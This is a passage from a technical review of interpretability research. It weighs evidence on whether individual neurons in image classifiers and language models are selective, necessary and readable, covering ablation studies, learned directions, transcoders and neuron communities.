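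In another test, the researchers used generated images instead of photographs. For each unit, they generated 100 images that strongly activated it and asked volunteers whether these had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59.3% of the units in the output layer, where training assigns one class to each unit. In the two hidden layers tested, the figures were 4.3% and 3.1%. When volunteers agreed on a name for a hidden unit, the name often conflicted with the other measures. For example, they called one unit "dogs", and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was computer monitors.

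These percentages underestimate how interpretable the units are. People were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect curve detector would have counted as uninterpretable.

Gale and colleagues then checked units that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors in newer networks. The unit with the best overlap score for "bus" in one version of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) had a precision of 0 for buses. None of the three bus units they plotted reached a precision of 0.75.

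They concluded that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but accepted that the threshold for using the term is a matter of choice. One standard they consider reasonable requires a unit to respond to most pictures of the class and to have more hits than false alarms. They think the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If so, "Monarch butterfly" is the wrong label, but another might be accurate, perhaps "orange and black pattern". Each photograph in ImageNet, the dataset AlexNet was trained on, also has only one label, so a picture labeled as a flower would count as a false alarm even if it had a butterfly in it.

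Their result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that these networks use one hidden unit per object. It is much weaker evidence against units for parts, patterns or textures, because the researchers measured selectivity only for whole classes.

### Whether selective units matter

A unit's response to a class doesn't show whether the network needs that unit. Morcos and colleagues tested this in 2018 by removing units one at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. They found little or no relationship between a unit's selectivity and the accuracy lost by removing it, and units with no obvious meaning mattered as much as selective ones. They warned that studying highly selective units "may be misleading".

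"On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization" reports that networks which had memorised randomly labelled pictures lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned something general when units were progressively removed. Relying heavily on a few units seems to go with memorising, so a well-trained network may be hard to explain through its most striking units.

Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. If removing a unit cuts accuracy on just one of 1,000 equally common classes from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 40 / 1,000 = 0.04 percentage points. Their own ablations, in the study that Freiesleben uses, confirmed that a unit's selectivity predicts the overall loss poorly, but it predicted the loss on particular classes well. Gale and colleagues accept that removing the most selective units tends to hurt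 the corresponding classes more than others, though they don't think this justifies calling the units detectors.

The two sets of ablations are consistent, because a unit can be very important for recognizing buses without being more important than other units to the network as a whole. The damage to particular classes is more informative about what a unit does than the damage to overall performance.

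### Redundant units

When units are redundant, removing them one at a time can make each seem unimportant even if the network depends on them. Suppose units A and B are both 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and the next layer decides "dog" whenever A + B is greater than 0.5. If we remove either unit, the sum for a dog is 1, which is still above 0.5, so the decision doesn't change. But if we remove both, the network can't recognise dogs.

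If the threshold is 1.5 instead, removing either unit makes the network miss every dog, so both seem necessary. The units still carry the same information, and only the next layer's threshold has changed. Ablating a single unit therefore measures how well the network performs without it, which depends on the rest of the network.

Removing groups of units can reveal redundancy, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and over 2.7 million triples, so researchers have to choose the groups in advance, for instance all units with the same label.

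*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, who found, like Morcos, that removing selective units one by one did no more harm than removing other units. But when they removed many units cumulatively, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos identify another limit of ablation, which applies to group ablation too. The network learned its weights with the removed units present, so training never pushed the other units to take over their function. A drop in performance therefore shows that the trained network uses the removed units, but not whether a network could have learned the task equally well without selective units.

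### Training networks to be less selective

To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos changed what training rewards. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, also from 2020, they added the class-conditional mean measure to the training objective:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity of the units.

A positive α rewards the network for having selective units, a negative α penalises it for having them, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

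Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm. In ResNet20, a small network that learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy on new pictures. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. In ResNet18, which learned 200 classes of small photographs, a reduction in selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A follow-up study found that less selective networks were also more accurate on corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones.

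So networks don't need class-selective units to be accurate, and adding more of them is harmful. But ordinary networks may still use the ones they have, because a network trained without such units may learn to do the task another way.

The penalty also applies only to selectivity for classes. A unit that responds equally to curves on wheels, coins and dogs' ears would have a low score, so a network could satisfy Leavitt and Morcos's objective and still have many units that people can interpret. An accurate network also has to separate the classes, so if single units don't do this, combinations of units must.

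Leavitt and Morcos propose an experiment to compare single units and distributed directions directly. A researcher first removes units selective for curves, which should hurt recognition of round objects in proportion to each unit's selectivity. The researcher then removes directions that represent curves but don't line up with any unit. If removing the directions does more damage, the network relies more on them than on the single units. This comparison would be a better test than either kind of ablation alone, provided the researcher removes a comparable amount of activity each time.

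### Comparing units with learned directions

By 2024 researchers had methods for finding meaningful directions, so they could compare single units with those directions, a stronger test than comparing them with a random rotation. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 560 people to make this comparison, using 80 neurons spread over 43 layers of ResNet50, an image classifier from 2015.

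For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and collected the layer's activations for those pictures in a table A, with one row per picture. They then approximated the table as a product,

A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D.

The columns of D are ten directions, and Z records how much of each direction a picture contains. Because contributions cannot cancel out, each picture tends to use only a few of the directions. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 pictures. Since it is built from the neuron's own top pictures, it should isolate the most common pattern in them.

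Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate the neuron or direction and nine that barely activate it, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the strong ones. They never had to name anything. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defines a neuron's score in this kind of task as the percentage of people who choose correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

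Colin and colleagues ran three versions, and 393 of the 560 participants passed the checks for attention and understanding:

| Version of the task | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Weak pictures chosen from classes similar to the strong ones | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs combined with computed images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The directions scored higher than the neurons every time, by between 4.7 and 8.9 points, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. People can pass the standard version without understanding the unit. For example, if all the weak pictures show monkeys and one of the new pictures does too, they can pick the other. The second version makes this harder by using weak pictures from similar classes. Only the neurons' average was lower in the second version, and the difference between versions was not statistically significant.

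Later work shows how large that shortcut can be. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the standard task, but replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the neuron detects. People were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. An earlier study had scored the two networks at 83% and 80%, which made ResNet50 look more readable, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order.

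Nobody has reported such a baseline for the learned directions in the 2024 study. If it is higher than the baseline for neurons, part of the directions' lead comes from elimination. Elimination is less likely to explain the whole lead, since the directions did best in the version with similar classes.

The direction also keeps only the most common pattern among the neuron's top pictures. If those pictures show cats, cars and a few foxes, a direction for cars alone will almost inevitably look more coherent than the neuron. Nobody tested the other nine directions, which might have been harder to understand. The results suggest that researchers can usually isolate a part of a neuron's responses that people find more uniform. Colin and colleagues call their score a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group pictures correctly without knowing why they belong together.

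They also reported that the network relied more on the directions than on the neurons. When they set a direction to zero, the network's score for a picture fell further than when they set a neuron to zero, except in the earliest group of layers. But a direction draws on many neurons, so removing it can take more out of the layer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) revised the study as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, with 481 recruits and a second network, VGG16. They still find that directions are easier to interpret, especially in deep layers, but they no longer find that ResNet50 relies more on them.

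Learned directions also vary in clarity from network to network. In the main part of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 377 people studied sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. They clicked where they thought a feature would be active in a new picture, and the researchers scaled the scores so that chance is 50. The median score was 86 for an ordinary classifier and 71 for DINOv2, a more capable general-purpose model of similar size. People who described DINOv2's features in writing were more confident than those who described any other model's, but they agreed with one another the least. A network's performance on other tasks didn't predict how readable its features were. So a result about neurons or directions in one network is weak evidence about other networks.

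### The retrained InceptionV1

These comparisons all take the network as given, but Cammarata asks whether its neurons would be easier to interpret if the network were better designed. When he and others first studied InceptionV1, almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He blames design problems that overloaded the late layers, made worse by weak tools for examining them. Engineers have since found ordinary ways to help deep layers learn. He retrained the network with such changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

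The strength of this comparison is that it holds size and data fixed. When Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy, so the improvement isn't just due to retraining or to his standards dropping over the years. He also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size, which agrees with the result of cutting layer 3b to ten neurons.

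Colin and colleagues found single neurons hardest to interpret in deep layers, where Cammarata finds almost all of them clear. The two results do conflict, but less than the headline numbers suggest, partly because the numbers measure different things. Cammarata reports the share of neurons that count as readable, while Colin reports the share of correct answers. People in Colin's study also did well above chance on neurons, and a neuron can be readable even when a direction derived from it is more readable.

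Directions should win this task even if Cammarata's account of polysemantic neurons is right. Suppose the cat and car neuron does detect V shapes, as he suggests. Someone who sees nine of its top pictures for a few seconds may find no connection, while nine car fronts are easy to match with a tenth. The direction for car fronts would then win, although "V shape" correctly describes everything the neuron detects. A neuron that responds to three unrelated things would produce the same answers, so the forced-choice task can't distinguish his hypothesis from superposition.

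The judges differ as much as the measures. The people Colin and colleagues recruited had less than 20 seconds per trial on average and no reason to care about image networks. Cammarata has been studying InceptionV1 since at least 2019 and calls the retrained version the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. Experience like his helps someone recognise a V shape that a newcomer would miss, but it also makes it easier to imagine a connection between unrelated pictures. Someone who has built a network hoping to make it readable is also not a neutral judge of the result.

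The results from the different networks are harder to reconcile. ResNet50 already has one well-known improvement of the kind Cammarata describes, connections that carry a layer's input around the layer and make deep networks easier to train. If any such change were enough, people should have had little trouble interpreting ResNet50's deep neurons. Either the particular combination of changes matters, or these neurons are also clear to an expert and only confusing in a quick test. Cammarata's result shows what one network can be like after redesign, but it doesn't remove the difficulty people had with ResNet50.

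The last layer is also an unusual place to look for readable neurons. In InceptionV1, it has 1,024 neurons just before an output with 1,000 classes, enough for roughly one per class. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original version had the same layer sizes and its neurons were mostly unreadable. Still, a high score in this layer is weaker evidence about networks in which concepts greatly outnumber neurons.

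Repeating Bau's rotation experiment on the new network would be a good check on the 99% result. Someone could rotate the last layer at random, mix the rotated units with the real ones, and ask people who don't know which is which to interpret them all. If people found nearly every real neuron clear but few of the rotated units, the result would reflect something about the neurons themselves. If they found most of the rotated units clear too, the 99% would be due more to how easily people see patterns in pictures.

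## Evidence from language models and other transformers

Much of the field gave up on interpreting the neurons of language models around 2023, partly because neurons scored poorly in two studies that year. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons and rated its neurons on a rubric worth up to 14 points. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Bills and colleagues used language models to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, in an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started. By that project's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

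Bricken and colleagues also compared neurons with the features of their sparse autoencoder. They used a language model to predict, from a description of each neuron or feature, whether that neuron or feature would make a given token more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These scores also depend on the size of the network and the quality of the descriptions. In a network with only 512 neurons, each one has to serve many purposes, while a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a common subject of recent studies, has 14,336. The language models that wrote descriptions in 2023 were also much weaker than today's, so some neurons may have scored poorly because their descriptions were poor.

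### Three claims about neurons

In 2026 several groups reported much better results for neurons. Their results support three different claims, which are easy to confuse:

- Few neurons matter for any one input.
- Each neuron has a role that a short description can capture.
- One neuron is enough to represent one concept.

Neurons aren't necessarily easy to interpret just because few are active at once. A network could use only five neurons on each input and still use each for a hundred unrelated purposes. Neurons can also have clear roles without any of them standing for a whole concept. In the reading model with units for letters, the unit for an initial "t" is easy to describe, but the network needs three more letter units to represent "time".

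### Counting the neurons behind a prediction

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons in its 32 layers, and used the following procedure:

1. Take pairs of sentence openings that differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The score m is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form over the other one.
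2. Estimate each neuron's contribution by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two openings by the rate at which m changes with that activation.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions, which form the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations.
4. Measure how much of the preference is left.

The measure in the last step is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing),

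where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the full model scores 5, the model with nothing scores 1 and the circuit scores 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. The researchers also ablated the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit contains all the important neurons, this should remove the preference.

Earlier comparisons had used circuits made of entries of the MLP's output. Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller. Sparse autoencoder features still did slightly better than neurons until contributions were estimated with RelP, a method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that match them on the given input. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results, and neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. The apparent advantage of autoencoders on this task had therefore come largely from the choice of baseline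 and attribution method.

Choosing between "is" and "are" is a narrow task, and the sentences came from four templates. Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on ordinary text instead of one task. In this mixture-of-experts model, most of each MLP layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons in each layer. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token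 about 6% less probability.

The 320 neurons can be different for every token, so the model may still need all its neurons to process many tokens. This experiment therefore doesn't identify a small part of the model that could work without the rest.

### Whether bigger models are sparser

The most detailed criticism of the sparsity result is a forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The post reports tests of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the researchers allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%, as in Tigges and colleagues' experiment, and measured how many neurons per token the model needed to stay within that limit. These are the results for the four families of ordinary models, in which all the neurons are available for every token:

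| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises. A neuron-by-neuron explanation of a single prediction by the largest model would have to cover 286,000 activations.

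The 2.9% limit on the rise in loss may exaggerate how much the number of neurons increases with model size, because it is usually stricter for larger models. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. A loss of 3.0 can rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 can rise by only 0.058.

The post also examines the model that Tigges and colleagues used, which has a shared expert that runs on every token. They left this expert untouched and did not count it. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the limit, so the model is still sparse, though less so than the original figure suggests.

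Another criticism is that routing may make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, a neuron in that expert may appear to respond only to code because it rarely receives anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting the tokens therefore seems to produce much of the selectivity. The researchers haven't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends less on which token it is handling.

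This is the group's first post on the forum, and in it they ask Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, for corrections. I would give it less weight than the papers, but the measurement is simple and other researchers can repeat it on the same open models. The result is evidence against the claim that few neurons matter, but it provides little evidence about whether each neuron is readable. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure.

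### One main job

Cammarata's figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. A neuron in a gated MLP can add or subtract its value vector, so he counts the two signs of its activation separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related offshoots, and that around 7% do two related things. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

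The percentage depends heavily on how far down a neuron's activation range the audit goes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and technologies of the period, such as steam engines. Auditors might disagree about whether this is one job or three. Mistakes in an audit can also make a neuron's jobs seem less related than they are. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the auditing tool analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear.

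Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the samples he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations, but he warns that these samples are small. He also says that the overall score is only a rough guide, which he included because early readers wanted a number.

"One main job, with related offshoots" is a broad category. A neuron can belong to it through recursive generalization, by spreading from one thing to related things, even if a short label would not help anyone predict its activity. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that existing methods force a single, often too vague, description on neurons that respond to several distinct patterns. If the audits are accurate, the 90% figure is therefore good evidence that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but weaker evidence that 90% of neurons have reliable labels.

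### Counting roles by their connections

Tigges and colleagues try to rely less on an auditor's sense of which contexts belong together. For each context in which a neuron is active, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then group contexts with similar connections into what they call modes, so two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode.

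Most of the neurons studied have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Counting modes uses the network's own connections, which is an advantage over asking whether a person thinks "Colorado" and "tornado" are related. It still requires some judgement, because someone has to decide how similar two patterns of connections must be to count as one mode.

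The researchers then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Putting the predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired after ablating the neuron.
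- **Input synthesis.** A language model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest test to pass. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, a million passages will include 1,000 active ones. A judge that misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages will pick out 950 of those, along with about 50,000 inactive ones, so only about 2% of its choices will be correct. Random text is also easy to distinguish from passages about Colorado, so a high score for a neuron that responds to Colorado doesn't show whether it would also respond to Utah.

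Simulation is more informative than the correlation that Bills and colleagues used, because it measures whether the description captures the activity that affects the model's predictions. The 73% is a share of the damage that can be repaired, so if an ablation does 100 units of damage and the best replacement could repair 80, the description repairs about 58. The figure also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd, so strong activations are a sensible place to start, but a description could still be badly wrong about the rest.

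Input synthesis shows that a neuron responds very strongly to what a description names, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds only to that. For example, if the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars were described as a cat detector, pictures generated from that description might well activate it strongly.

The choice of text affects all of these tests. Labels for the same BERT neuron changed when Bolukbasi and colleagues switched datasets. In a forum post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a similar concern about the two Goodfire studies and asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make models behave strangely. The post suggests that an explanation of a model's behaviour should at least be more informative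 than reading the prompt. A neuron labelled "Colorado" easily passes a test on an article about Denver, but people most need explanations for unusual inputs.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap look at a neuron's output. They note that earlier researchers mostly judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it, although its effect on the model depends on the vector it adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in the names of both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. Its automatic description, generated from the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention "John".

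They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a researcher labelling them doesn't have to learn a new interpretation of the same vector for each layer.

The 1% figure concerns neurons that have several meanings at once, so the other 99% do not necessarily have only one meaning each. A neuron can add its vector in one case and subtract it in another, and the two may have different effects that are each easy to name. Later layers may also use the same vector for different purposes depending on the context. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by other Anthropic researchers three months earlier, describes neurons as contributing to several features of a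 computation depending on the context. To decide between these views for the "John" neuron, a researcher could check whether the same later neurons use its output for the password question and the Gospel question.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder learns its own units to imitate an MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of these units resemble the MLP's neurons, although nothing requires them to. Each transcoder unit, which they call a feature, has one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output. They call it a neuron feature if both vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of a single neuron.

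They examined 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 5.9% to 37.1% of the transcoder's features, with a higher share in larger models. These neuron features are active much more often than other features, so they account for 57.9% to 82.8% of all activations. Neuron features are rare in early layers.

Neuron features also tend to reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random starting point. Here are the counts for one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

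| Features in the transcoder | Also found in another run | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smaller transcoder, 94% of neuron features reappear, compared with about 9% of other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders find in the MLP. The larger transcoder makes this less convincing, because just over half of the features that reappear there do not match a neuron. Some of those may be stable directions that no neuron captures.

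Training can also lead a transcoder to copy neurons, because its target is a sum with one term per neuron, and copying a neuron that contributes a lot to that sum reduces the error. The overlap is therefore strong evidence that individual neurons contribute much of the output of late layers, but it would occur even if nobody could interpret those neurons.

The researchers measured readability by testing how well someone can tell a unit's activating examples from other text. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from across the whole activation range. The transcoder features that match neurons are active about a third as often as those neurons, which suggests that the transcoder keeps the part of a neuron's range that is easier to interpret and leaves out the rest.

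Neurons also miss narrow concepts. One test used the transcoder feature that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that activated these features most contained the matching phrase 75.6% of the time. The figure was close to zero for neurons, and 20.1% for those in a newer mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons. Someone who wants a separate unit for each phrase will do better with a transcoder, although a combination of neurons may carry the same information.

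The two methods also had different strengths as replacements for the MLP. Keeping only the strongest neuron activations reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than always guessing the average. After the researchers added a trained linear correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the MLP's output was still reconstructed less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. But because the correction was trained, this result doesn't come from the model's own neurons alone.

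### Looking for grandmother cells in medical records

None of these results requires a neuron that responds to one concept and nothing else. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for such a neuron in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The study used emergency department records and treated standard diagnostic codes, such as the code for transport accidents, as the concepts.

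They first ranked all N units by how much information each gives about a concept. A unit's surprisal for the concept is

s = −ln(rank / N),

so it is high for the units near the top of the ranking. Its selectivity for the concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts. A unit that stands out for one concept only would have a selectivity close to 1.

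With 12 layers of 192 units, N is 2,304. The most selective unit the researchers report, for congenital malformations, has a surprisal of 6.13, which means it ranked fifth. Its selectivity was 0.73. Most units did not stand out for any concept. The researchers picked the best combination of unit and concept for each of four prediction tasks, and the result was statistically significant for two of the tasks. They conclude that TabPFN has some moderately selective units, but they found no grandmother cells.

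The top-ranked unit can still be a weak one, because a ranking puts some unit first even if none is very informative about the concept. The choice of units also limits what we can conclude, because they are entries of each layer's output, as in the BERT study, rather than activations inside an MLP. There was little reason to expect such entries to match diagnostic codes. TabPFN's MLP neurons might be more selective.

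Shone and Dunlap found that a researcher usually has to alter many neurons in a language model before it gives a wrong answer about a fact. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so the fact is distributed over neurons that a researcher can interpret individually.

### Six neurons for "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of how neurons share a task. The researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together and then worked out what the groups do, rather than choosing a task and looking for its neurons.

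1. For each of ten million pieces of text, estimate how much each neuron affects the model's top prediction ŷ. The estimate is |h × ∂ln p(ŷ)/∂h|, where h is the neuron's activation. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together much more often than chance predicts. For example, if each is in the top five for 10,000 texts, chance predicts about 10 texts in common, and the researchers' threshold would require about 35.
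3. Use an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups, which the researchers call communities.
4. Test each community on new text by ablating it, and then by keeping it and ablating the other neurons in the same layers.

They measure the effect of an ablation with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities p and the new ones q,

D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w)),

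where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w. It is 0 if nothing changes. Suppose there are only two possible words and the model gives one of them a probability of 90%. If an ablation lowers that to 33%, D is about 0.7, and if it lowers it to 62%, D is about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues call a community necessary if ablating it gives at least 0.7, and sufficient if keeping only the community gives at most 0.2. They also require that ablating the whole set of layers gives at least 0.7, since otherwise it would be trivial for a community to be sufficient. In all these tests of layers, they leave a few neurons alone that matter for a large share of all text.

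One community has six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which would need "a".

The researchers tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 texts ending in "an". Ablating the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons made almost no difference. When they instead kept the six plus four of the neurons that matter for a large share of all text, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

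Ablating the six neurons did more harm than ablating nearly everything in their layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Perhaps some of the remaining neurons make words like "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 texts on which the community passes the tests and removed its members in every possible combination, with the other neurons in those layers already ablated:

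| Members of the group still active | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group of six changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Shilov and colleagues describe the group as "redundant voting", in which the neurons push in the same direction with different strengths and several combinations are enough to produce the effect.

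The group of six neurons therefore supports the claim that few neurons matter, and the description "promotes vowel-initial words after 'an'" seems right for them together. The group is also evidence against a simple version of the claim that one neuron represents one concept, because none of the six is necessary and the layer 14 neuron alone does not meet the researchers' standard for sufficiency.

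The example also doesn't show whether neurons are the best units for explaining this behaviour. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may repeatedly reinforce one or two shared directions. If all six neurons add roughly the same vector to the residual stream, a single direction might describe the mechanism more simply.

Some groups are less redundant. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron from layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

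### One prompt in ten

Thousands of communities passed the tests on at least some text. Together, they account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3% of new prompts. For a baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller version of the experiment, the real communities covered 9.94% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%, so roughly a third of the coverage doesn't depend on which neurons are grouped together.

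Accounting for one layer's contribution to a prediction also falls far short of explaining the prediction. Coverage is 8.7% if a single community has to account for at least four layers, and 3.3% if it has to account for at least twelve. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the search excluded the last two.

A language model sorted one set of communities by what they do. Of the prompts those communities cover, 31.3% involve common phrases like "each other", 19.6% suppressing a particular word, 19.4% formatting and 15.3% grammar. Only 2.9% involve retrieving information or computing something, such as a sum. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate, but the pattern suggests that their method works best for frequent, local decisions with one right answer. They speculate that dedicating neurons to such decisions benefits a model, though common behaviours are also easier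 for the method to find.

The other 90% of prompts may still depend on small groups. The method covers only the last token, so it misses neurons that matter only at earlier tokens. At each level of detail, it also puts every neuron in a single community, which could split up groups that share a member. When the researchers checked their estimate against neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic, it recovered 61% to 93% of them, depending on the task, so it probably misses some important neurons elsewhere too. The 10.3% found so far by this one method is therefore not an upper limit on how much of the model small groups of neurons could explain.

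## The case for interpreting single units, and its costs

In the best-documented example from Llama, no single neuron was necessary for choosing the word after "an". Several groups still prefer neurons as the parts of an explanation, and their reasons go beyond readability. Tigges and colleagues want to study a model "on its own terms rather than through a learned proxy", and Cammarata complains that research on learned features usually ignores the original network. Their reasoning amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

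1. An explanation of a network should use parts that the network itself uses.
2. Neurons are such parts, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.
3. A probe's direction depends on the researcher's labelled data, and a learned dictionary (the set of directions in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder) depends on its training objective and size.
4. Therefore, explanations in terms of neurons add fewer outside choices.

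An outside choice changes the parts used in the explanation without changing the network. Retraining a dictionary, for example, gives a different set of features for the same network. Retraining the network also gives it different neurons, but then there is a different network to explain.

The first premise isn't enough by itself, because a network also uses each of its weights, and a list of eight billion weights wouldn't be a useful explanation. The parts also have to be readable, so the case for neurons still depends on evidence from language models about how readable neurons are.

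For probes, the third premise is easy to support. When Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for the same concepts on two collections of photographs, the two vectors for a concept were nearly perpendicular. Dictionaries need more discussion because no one labels the data they learn from.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they can't be divided into smaller ones. Curt Tigges, a co-author, was also the first author of the 2026 paper on neurons.

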